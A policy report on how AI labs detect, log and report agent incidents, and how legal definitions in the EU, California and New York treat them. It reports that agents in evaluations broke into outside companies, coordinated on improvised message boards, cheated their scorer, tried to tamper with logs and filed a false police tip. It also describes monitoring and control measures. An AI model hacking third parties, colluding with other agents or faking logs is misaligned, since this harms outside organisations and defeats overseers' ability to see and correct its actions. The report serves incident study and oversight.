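OpenAI was also lucky to find evidence of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had set off the alert on 19 July by separately targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure, and investigators found the stolen credentials while looking into that. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection only when they compared their findings.

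Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several warnings. Monitoring worked in most of these cases. In May, a team saw the behaviour, but no wider response followed. In June, the alert worked and the responders correctly identified its source, but the on-call staff let the test continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it more than a week earlier.

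The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. The test measured how well models could hack, so staff would have expected some suspicious activity. OpenAI also says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, is a common problem in training and testing. Someone who regularly sees agents cheat may reasonably treat one more case as routine. OpenAI nevertheless accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

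OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests, having previously concentrated it on the coding agents that its own staff use. It estimates that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert in June had reached the right people two weeks before the break-in without stopping the test. A new rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

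Outsiders have checked only part of this history. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, describe their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled them.

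Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigators' work, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and that the agents' efforts to get cheating past the test's scorer sometimes included attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is somewhat reassuring, although a successful attempt would be harder to observe than a failed one.

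### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case that Fischer and Presta reported, the agent entered the Australian portal in June, and OpenAI itself discovered the breach. OpenAI then took a month to tell the Australian government. This was a delay in reporting rather than detection, since OpenAI was already investigating the breach while the organisation that most needed the information did not have it.

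Even then, a message sent to a general public inbox can easily sit unread. A lab needs someone whose job is to send such notices, and the organisations it might affect need an address where someone will read them.

### Anthropic's disclosures in July and October

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own test records. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four of those six runs affected the same organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the incidents on 30 July and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

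The earliest incident dated from April, so three to four months passed before anyone outside Anthropic could learn from it. According to The State of AI, an industry news site, Anthropic said that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had the transcripts in its records the whole time, but it might not have looked at them for months if OpenAI had said nothing about Hugging Face.

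Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models reached the internet because of a faulty configuration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic could review the test runs because it had the transcripts. A lab that leaves both testing and record-keeping to a contractor would first have to ask for the transcripts, which the contractor may already have deleted.

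Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in in September, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. On 9 October, it published the cases that included the false police tip and the visa applications. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

They also went unnoticed for a long time. According to a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the model submitted the police tip on 18 July, about ten weeks before Anthropic discovered these incidents. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The first of the visa applications dated from May.

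The model was told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nobody had explicitly barred it from submitting forms. An alarm designed to detect break-ins would probably not have gone off when the model typed two sentences into a public web page. The police could not easily have spotted the problem either, because the model left the name and contact fields blank, as an anonymous human tipster might.

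The table summarises the delays.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | Time until the lab knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start | Public told on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI | Discovery date not given here | Australian government told a month after discovery |
| Earliest Anthropic break-in | April | Anthropic, in a review of old logs | About 3 months or more | Public told on 30 July |
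| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | About 10 weeks | Police told in early October |

### Searching old logs

Anthropic's July search was a look-back review, in which a lab searches old logs for incidents it missed when they happened. After learning of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also carried out such reviews, covering millions of past training and test runs. OpenAI found that agents had learned to improvise channels to communicate with one another during training, and that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

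A small sample would probably have missed Anthropic's incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A 50 per cent chance would have required reading about 15,400. A reviewer who read a random half of the transcripts would have had only a 23 per cent chance of finding all three incidents, because two of them occurred in a single run each. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad run they read.

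Reading every transcript by hand is also impractical. At ten minutes per transcript, the 141,006 runs would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work. Labs therefore have to use software, including AI models, for most of the search, and they will miss any kind of incident that the software cannot detect, however many transcripts it processes.

What a review finds also depends on what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic published its July findings 12 days after the false police tip, but that review covered cybersecurity tests, and the incidents it reported were all intrusions into other organisations' systems. A tip submitted through a public form would not have matched that description. A shared scheme could send its members a description of each new kind of incident as soon as it receives one, and ask them to report back even if they find nothing.

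A lab cannot find past incidents this way if it has deleted the logs. A lab that kept logs for 90 days and began its search on 21 July would have lost everything from before 22 April, possibly including the records of the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. With a 60-day limit, the record of the police tip would have been deleted before Anthropic discovered it. A 30-day limit would have erased the May log entries from OpenAI's software store before anyone connected the agents to Hugging Face. Companies often choose such limits to save storage or protect privacy, long before they know which incidents they will need to investigate.

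### What hospitals leave out

Hospitals have had the same problem for longer, and outsiders have measured it. In 2012, the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. The study began with a sample of 780 patients on Medicare (the American insurance programme for older and disabled people) who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers read the patients' medical records to find cases in which care had harmed them, and the Inspector General found about 14 per cent of those cases in the hospitals' own incident systems.

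Staff had generally known that something was wrong with the patient, since the reviewers found the evidence in the staff's own notes. According to hospital administrators, staff did not regard about 62 per cent of the events as reportable. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect of the treatment. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported in that case.

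The Inspector General repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Capturing half of the events is much better than capturing 14 per cent, but it is still poor for organisations that had run incident systems for many years. Staff again explained many of the gaps by saying that they had not considered the event to be harm or did not usually record events of that kind.

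Hospitals are an imperfect comparison for AI labs, because a nurse sees the patient several times a day, while nobody may ever read the transcript of a test run. Labs could therefore be worse than hospitals at noticing incidents, although they can search their transcripts by computer, which a hospital cannot do with a nurse's memory. The reasons for not reporting incidents do seem to apply to labs too. A researcher might see reward hacking as "a known side effect" and so leave it out of an incident system.

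Hospital records also suggest that labs could take an easy first step by comparing their incident reports with their engineers' bug reports and chat channels, which may mention misbehaving agents that nobody has entered as incidents. In the hospitals, most of the missing events were already in the patients' notes, so better detection would not have been enough to get them reported. Someone had to compare the notes with the incident system.

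### Keeping better records

Several recent proposals aim to make sure that the evidence exists when somebody needs it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what an investigator would need to test each of them. They divide the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or its standing instructions.
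- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

To tell these apart, they recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools. The logs should include the agent's written reasoning where possible. In the case of the police tip, for instance, the submitted form shows what the model did, but only its reasoning could show whether it believed the website was part of the test. Public databases seldom contain such material because companies consider it sensitive.

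The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers more of the steps between an action and a report. It advises labs to send any network traffic that agents need through a monitored gateway, which would also give them one place to record it. It also advises them to agree in advance on criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and to set up channels for outsiders to report problems to them. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI compare their evidence sooner.

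The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later parts of the guidance. Labs should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not, and have a policy for shutting agents down when monitors fail or somebody tampers with them. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the environment in which it ran, as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting any agents, they should check that logging and monitoring work.

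Two pieces of this advice can conflict. The guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, so that agents cannot leave messages or tools behind for one another. But a lab that destroys each test environment at the end of a run also destroys the evidence in it. The police tip came to light about ten weeks after the event, by which time a single-use environment would have been destroyed. To preserve the evidence, a lab that uses such environments would have to copy the logs during the run to storage that the agent cannot reach. This would also protect the logs from the kind of tampering that the investigators saw at OpenAI.

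The guidance is voluntary, so a lab may ignore any part of it. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its general guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. CISA has published a logging guide for federal agencies. Its test, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, is whether an organisation could use the logs it has collected to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. A lab could apply the same test by staging a harmless incident and asking a different team, a few months later, to work out what happened.

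Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping logs for longer. Prompts and transcripts can contain medical details, business secrets and private messages. Removing names may not be enough, because researchers have shown how attackers can re-identify people in such data, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Some business customers will only use a model if its developer keeps none of their data.

Anthropic has tried to satisfy these customers without giving up monitoring. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated checks for misuse. These checks can catch problems the lab already knows how to recognise. But if another lab discloses a new kind of incident a month later, Anthropic will have no old transcripts to search for similar cases and will have to depend on its customers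 to notice and report them.

The privacy objection is much weaker for a lab's own tests, which need not involve customer data. The Hugging Face break-in and most of Anthropic's disclosed cases happened during tests. A scheme could therefore require members to keep test logs for a year or more and set shorter limits for customers' conversations. However, logs from the Hugging Face incident would include stolen passwords and working attack methods, so a lab would have to guard such logs closely and remove those details before sharing anything.

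Cost is a reasonable objection to preserving complete test environments and model weights, but not transcripts. If each transcript took up 4 megabytes, those from all 141,006 of Anthropic's test runs would fit into about 560 gigabytes, less than one ordinary hard drive holds. Copies of test environments and weights take up far more space. Weights are also dangerous to leave unsecured, particularly those of a model that has just broken into another company. OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which keeps them available to investigators while making it harder for researchers to run them again.

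## Definitions and thresholds that leave incidents out

When a lab finds that one of its agents has misbehaved, someone has to decide whether the behavior meets the rules' definition of an incident and so must be reported. A cross-lab scheme can write its own definition, but large labs already have legal reporting duties, and their lawyers have probably built internal procedures around the legal wording. A scheme that copies this wording will also leave out the incidents that the law leaves out.

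### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
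- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the Act requires reports about "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. OpenAI and other developers signed a Code of Practice in 2025 that sets out the Article 55 duty in more detail. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the Article 55 duty already applies, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. From then on, businesses that use high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, first to the system's provider and then to the authorities.

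California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which can take four forms:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
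- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

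New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version uses California's definition, as does Illinois's SB 315. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. They add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so it may be able to clarify the threshold without new legislation.

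| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise up to 15 | Main duties apply from December 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | EU AI Office | Similar range of 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force |
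| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The lab must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a New York developer may amend its report if it later learns more. California has the same provision. But neither state requires amendments, so a short first report may remain the only one.

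The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition, which is not binding but serves as an international benchmark. It covers roughly the same kinds of harm as the EU's definition, but it counts any harm to property and does not require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be serious or irreversible. It also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

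Reports filed under the state laws do not automatically reach other labs. California's officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to the statutory text on the legal research site CounselStack. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly summary that leaves out company names.

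The rules may change again. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has its own definition of a critical safety incident. The bill would also override some state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

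### How the wording excludes incidents

Four choices account for most of what these definitions leave out: whether harm must have happened, how severe it must be, whether incidents during testing count, and how much the lab must know about the cause.

The EU and OECD definitions require actual harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, calls such definitions "damage-centered". It contrasts them with "concern-centered" definitions, which also include near misses and hazards. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts "near harm" events.

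If a rule requires labs to report an incident only when it causes harm, whether a lab has to report can depend on luck. If agents from two labs break into two hospitals in the same way, and one happens to crash a machine that is keeping a patient alive, only that agent's lab clearly has a serious incident to report, although both labs have the same faulty safeguard. Similarly, the clause on weights in California's law would not require a report if thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that labs should have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when it causes no harm.

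Severity thresholds can use numbers or adjectives. Numbers are easier to apply consistently, but California's are very high. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law requires reports only after massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little from them that they would not already know. The EU's adjectives, such as "irreversible", leave more room for argument. If an AI system caused a power cut that engineers fixed in six hours, its provider could argue that the disruption was reversible and therefore not a serious incident, however many homes lost power.

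The OECD definition includes harm from the development of AI systems, so an incident during a test can count. California's law also covers development and storage in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model. Only its deception clause exempts certain tests. This exemption makes sense because researchers who test whether a model will deceive them are trying to provoke deception, and they might otherwise have to report their successful experiments.

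Some rules also require a lab to work out why something happened before it knows whether to report it. To apply California's deception clause, for example, staff must decide whether an agent was hiding its actions or just using every available means to finish a task. Arnold and Llerena object that this often takes an investigation, which the report is meant to inform. The draft rules of SAFE, the scheme that Nvidia's alliance proposed, avoid this problem by making intent irrelevant.

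Judging the cause is hardest when several systems are involved. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that a single system causes each incident. One of its examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. In such a case, each company could honestly conclude that its own system had not caused the problem, and nobody would file a report.

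### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's production systems. The breach was most likely an incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm to property even when the harm is not serious. On an ordinary reading, breaking into another company's systems is harm to property.

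It is less clear whether the breach was a serious incident under EU law. It killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The closest outcome in the legal definition is "serious harm to property", and lawyers could disagree about whether compromised servers and stolen credentials are serious enough. Hennis, who advises companies on AI compliance, thinks the breach fits the Act's framework.

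OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. The most likely basis is Article 55 and the Code of Practice, since the models were general-purpose and the main high-risk duties don't apply yet. It is unclear which outcome, if any, OpenAI thought the breach had caused. Companies sometimes notify a regulator as a precaution, so the notification doesn't prove that the law required it.

Another OpenAI incident fell more clearly below the EU's threshold. Agents posted messages to one another on several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki. Hennis concludes that a few unwanted posts on an abandoned site meet none of the four outcomes. OpenAI later said that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the posts for weeks.

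California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In the statements Mission Local quotes, officials did not explain which part of the definition the breach failed to meet, but most of the answer is clear from the definition's text. Nobody was injured, which rules out the clauses on weights and loss of control, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. That leaves the deception clause, which applies only if several conditions are all met.

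The clause applies only if the agents used deception against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had altered the logs its monitors ultimately receive. But the clause applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques", and a failed attempt may be enough.

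The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and published interpretations of this condition conflict. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer. Their interpretation fits the wording better, but the compliance departments of two labs could also disagree about what the wording means.

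Finally, the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage is far from a disaster that harms more than 50 people. One could reply that about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, which is the kind of warning one would expect before a disaster. The definition gives no way to choose between these views.

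Snow spoke before METR published its findings. After they came out, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but the statement doesn't address the faked logs.

A lab would have had to decide even earlier than the state did. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If that counts as the date of discovery, California's 15-day deadline fell on 4 August, about three weeks before METR's report. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from the same date, would have fallen on 23 July, so labs in New York may have to judge whether a model was deceptive before anyone has read most of its logs.

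Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, the state could receive no reports even if every company complied, so a lack of reports would not show whether companies were complying.

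### An attempted break-in that fails

Suppose an agent in a similar test finds a software company's login page, tries four passwords, and gives up when none of them works. The company may never notice. The lab's safeguards failed just as they would have in a successful break-in. Only the company's choice of passwords prevented one, and another company might have weaker passwords.

The table shows how the two events would probably fare under different definitions, including the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

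| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Failed login attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably an incident | Not an incident, because no harm resulted |
| EU "serious incident" | Arguable | Not an incident |
| California and New York | Not reportable, according to California officials | Almost certainly not reportable |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Possibly a "near harm" event |
| US agencies' guidance | Control incident | Control incident or near miss, depending on which limits the agent broke |
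| SAFE draft | Reportable | Reportable only if it is one of "certain near misses" |

The California entry would be less certain if the agent had deleted the records of its failed logins. The deception clause doesn't require harm, which makes some sense because a lab that can't trust its logs may miss much worse events. But it means that a harmless attempt the agent tried to conceal could be reportable while a successful break-in at another company, with accurate logs, isn't.

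Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal proposal, might cover attempts more directly. It would give companies seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS, a financial technology news site. These would include models attempting to evade human oversight, so an attempt would not have to succeed to be reportable. Whether four failed logins would count as evading oversight would depend on whether the agent had to get around a restriction to reach the login page.

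### Two labs, one rule

Members can also apply the same rule honestly and still report different things. For example, a scheme might require members to report "any significant unauthorised action by an AI system". Lab A takes "significant" to mean that the action affected somebody outside the lab, while Lab B takes it to mean that the action revealed something worrying about the model. Both interpretations are reasonable. In the same month, each lab has the same six events.

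| Event | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters a supplier's server and copies a file | Reports | Reports |
| Agent tries to log in to an outside company's server and fails | Does not report | Reports |
| Agent switches off its own monitor during an isolated test | Does not report | Reports |
| Agent misreads a request and deletes a customer's folder | Reports | Does not report |
| Agent sends 200 duplicate emails to a customer's contacts | Reports | Does not report |
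| Agent uses twice its permitted computing time | Does not report | Does not report |

Lab A's and Lab B's agents behaved identically, and each lab files three reports, but the two sets of reports have only one kind of event in common. The matching totals make the scheme appear consistent, yet an analyst might conclude from the reports that Lab A's agents are careless with customers and that Lab B's agents try to escape supervision.

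To find this problem, the host would have to ask both labs what they had decided not to report, or give them the same list of invented events and compare their answers. Checking the reports for errors would not reveal it, because every report is accurate. The second method takes little work, and the host could use it before the scheme opens. It could then replace "significant" with a list of actions, and publish its decision on each disputed example so that members treat similar cases the same way.

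### Wide and narrow thresholds

In September 2026, GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting laws, two of which would widen the threshold. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified under these rules, and the failed login probably would have too. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious near misses, so that scrutiny of an event doesn't depend only on its consequences.

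The main argument for a wide threshold is that it gives early warning. The Straits Times quotes Singapore's prime minister as saying that failures below existing reporting requirements "can still offer valuable lessons for everyone". Early reports are particularly useful for AI because labs often run new models internally before releasing them. Arnold and Llerena expect labs to be the first users of their own most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If the rules covered only released products, other labs might learn of a new failure only when their own customers encountered it.

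The Frontier Model Forum prefers narrow rules because it worries about the volume of reports and about vague definitions. Both are real problems, but they have different solutions. A rule can be both broad and precise. For example, "report every attempt by an agent to log in to a system that its operator did not authorise it to use" covers many harmless events, yet two labs would usually agree on what it means. California's deception clause covers very little, and informed people still disagree about its meaning.

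Evidence on how many reports a wide rule would produce is limited. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs found three intrusions into outside organisations. If failed attempts were a hundred times as common, a rule like the one above would have added about 300 events, which a small team could read. A rule that covered every instance of an agent cheating on a test would produce far more, since OpenAI describes such cheating as common. The volume therefore depends more on which near misses a scheme covers than on whether it covers any.

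A host with too few staff can fail to handle even a modest number of reports. The Future Society warns that incident rules often assume regulators have the expertise to interpret what companies tell them and the authority to act on it, and that this is rarely true. Widening the threshold to include more incidents does not help if nobody reads the reports.

Broad rules also take up the labs' time, particularly if every event needs a full investigation and a lawyer's approval. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for little information about most events and requiring demanding disclosures only for a narrower group. They also suggest periodic reports, which would let a lab list its less urgent events together, say every three months. The failed login would probably need only a line in a quarterly list, giving the date, the target and the reason the agent got that far.

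Legal certainty is a better argument for narrow rules. A lab that could face a penalty for failing to report is entitled to know in advance what it must report. This counts against another of Arnold and Llerena's proposals, to base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. For example, they would include "unexpected" information, but what surprises one lab may be routine at another. They recognise that the scope would need refining and want regulators to have the power to refine it.

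However, frequent refinement makes the counts in a shared pool harder to compare over time. If a scheme adds failed logins to its list in March, reports will rise in April even if agents behave no worse. The host could keep a separate count under the old rule for a year or so to show how much of the rise came from the new wording.

### A required core and a voluntary channel

Several proposals would require reports of some incidents and invite voluntary reports of a wider range. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 that the US require organisations to report certain incidents, encourage voluntary reports of others, and let members of the public submit their own. The Future Society's participants discussed combining a broad definition of an incident with mandatory reports for severe cases and voluntary channels for near misses. GovAI would require reports of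 near misses, but the Frontier Model Forum would not.

California law already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although the state has to review only the reports that come from developers. The law also encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier category, but only if those incidents meet the definition of a critical safety incident. It does not specifically encourage them to report less serious events, such as a near miss on a lab's most capable model.

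Experience in healthcare suggests that a reporting scheme cannot rely mainly on voluntary reports. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A lab might report 40 near misses one year and 10 the next because its agents improved, or because the employee who used to write the reports left. A host can still use voluntary reports to learn how failures happened, but it should count them separately from the required ones.

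The scheme should require members to report some near misses. The best candidates are those that staff can identify from logs without judging a model's motives: an agent's attempt to enter an outside system without authorisation, an attempt to copy model weights, or interference with monitoring. Members could report these whether or not harm followed, with a brief notice for minor cases and a fuller report for serious ones. Labs would still have to define "authorisation" carefully, but they could decide whether to file without having to predict a catastrophe.

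A core like this would miss the false police tip and the incomplete visa applications, because Anthropic's models sent them through public websites. Members could report such cases through the voluntary channel, and if several labs did, the host could add unauthorised submissions to the core.

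## Why a lab may withhold a report, and what changes its mind

A lab can find an incident, agree that it meets the reporting threshold, and still decide not to report it. The lab bears the burden of reporting, while other companies get most of the benefit. Schemes try to change that decision by making it safer to report or riskier to stay silent, but there is a serious objection to each method.

### What a report costs and who benefits

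Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, identify four worries for a developer that is thinking of joining a reporting scheme. It may leak intellectual property, damage its reputation, increase its legal liability, or take these risks while its rivals stay out. Some of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, so they had seen the problem from a lab's side. A fuller list of costs would include these:

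- People who suffered harm may sue and use the report as evidence.
- Regulators may investigate, including matters that the report mentions only in passing.
- Customers and investors may lose confidence. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, cite a study in which companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach.
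- Rivals may learn about an unreleased model or a training method.
- Competition authorities may object if the members exchange commercially sensitive details.
- Engineers and lawyers have to write the report, often in the same week that they are repairing the fault.

The lab already knows what happened, so it learns little from its own report. It may get some advice from the host and some credit for being open. The other members get a warning about a failure they may not have seen yet. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the burden of filing a report is 10, and that the report is worth 2 to the lab itself and 5 to each of five other labs. The total benefit is 27, nearly three times the burden, but the filing lab is worse off by 8.

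### A simple decision rule

Silence also has a cost, because the event may come to light anyway. Let C be the cost of reporting and b the lab's private benefit. Let d be the chance that an unreported event comes to light, and L the loss the lab then suffers for having kept quiet. A lab that considers only its own interest reports when

dL > C − b

With C = 10, b = 2 and L = 40, the lab reports only if d exceeds 8/40, or 0.2. If legal protection cuts C to 4, the threshold falls to 2/40, or 0.05.

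The chance of discovery, d, varies widely between incidents. Once Hugging Face had announced its break-in and begun to investigate, OpenAI could hardly expect its agents' part in it to stay secret. A failed login may leave a trace only in the lab's own logs, so d might be 0.02. The lab's expected loss from silence is then 0.8, and even the protected lab, which loses a net 2 by reporting, would keep quiet. To collect reports of near misses, a scheme has to reduce the lab's loss from reporting them to almost nothing.

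Anthropic's July disclosure fits the rule poorly. Two of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered had not noticed, so the chance of discovery looked low, yet Anthropic published the incidents. It may have expected closer scrutiny after OpenAI's announcement, valued a reputation for openness, or thought that disclosure was right. Anyone can make the rule fit by adjusting b or d afterwards, so the rule is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting what a particular lab will do.

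The rule also treats the lab as a single person. In practice, the engineer who found the incident may worry about a promotion and the lawyer about a lawsuit, and neither personally bears L.

A lab must also find an incident before it can decide whether to report it, and reporting rules can affect how hard it looks. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the economic model in Laube and Böhme (2015), *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, firms with a duty to share instead spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices may shift spending back towards prevention. The extra detection would be fairly welcome in a pool that is short of reports.

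### Free riding

A member that receives every warning and contributes none is free riding. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed this temptation with a model of two firms that want to keep hackers out. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security and what fraction of its security information to share. Firm 1 minimises

P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

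Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending, θ₂ is the fraction that firm 2 shares, P is the probability of a breach at firm 1, and L₁ is the loss from a breach. Both firms' spending lowers P, with diminishing returns, and help from the other firm never makes a firm's own spending more productive. The model also assumes that neither firm profits from the other's breaches. That assumption favours sharing, since a real firm may win customers when a rival has a breach.

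In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own and can share either half or nothing. The table gives the resulting spending in the four cases. Both firms are equally secure in all of them, so each prefers to spend less.

| | Firm 2 shares half | Firm 2 shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 shares half | Each spends 6.7 | Firm 1 spends 10, firm 2 spends 5 |
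| Firm 1 shares nothing | Firm 1 spends 5, firm 2 spends 10 | Each spends 10 |

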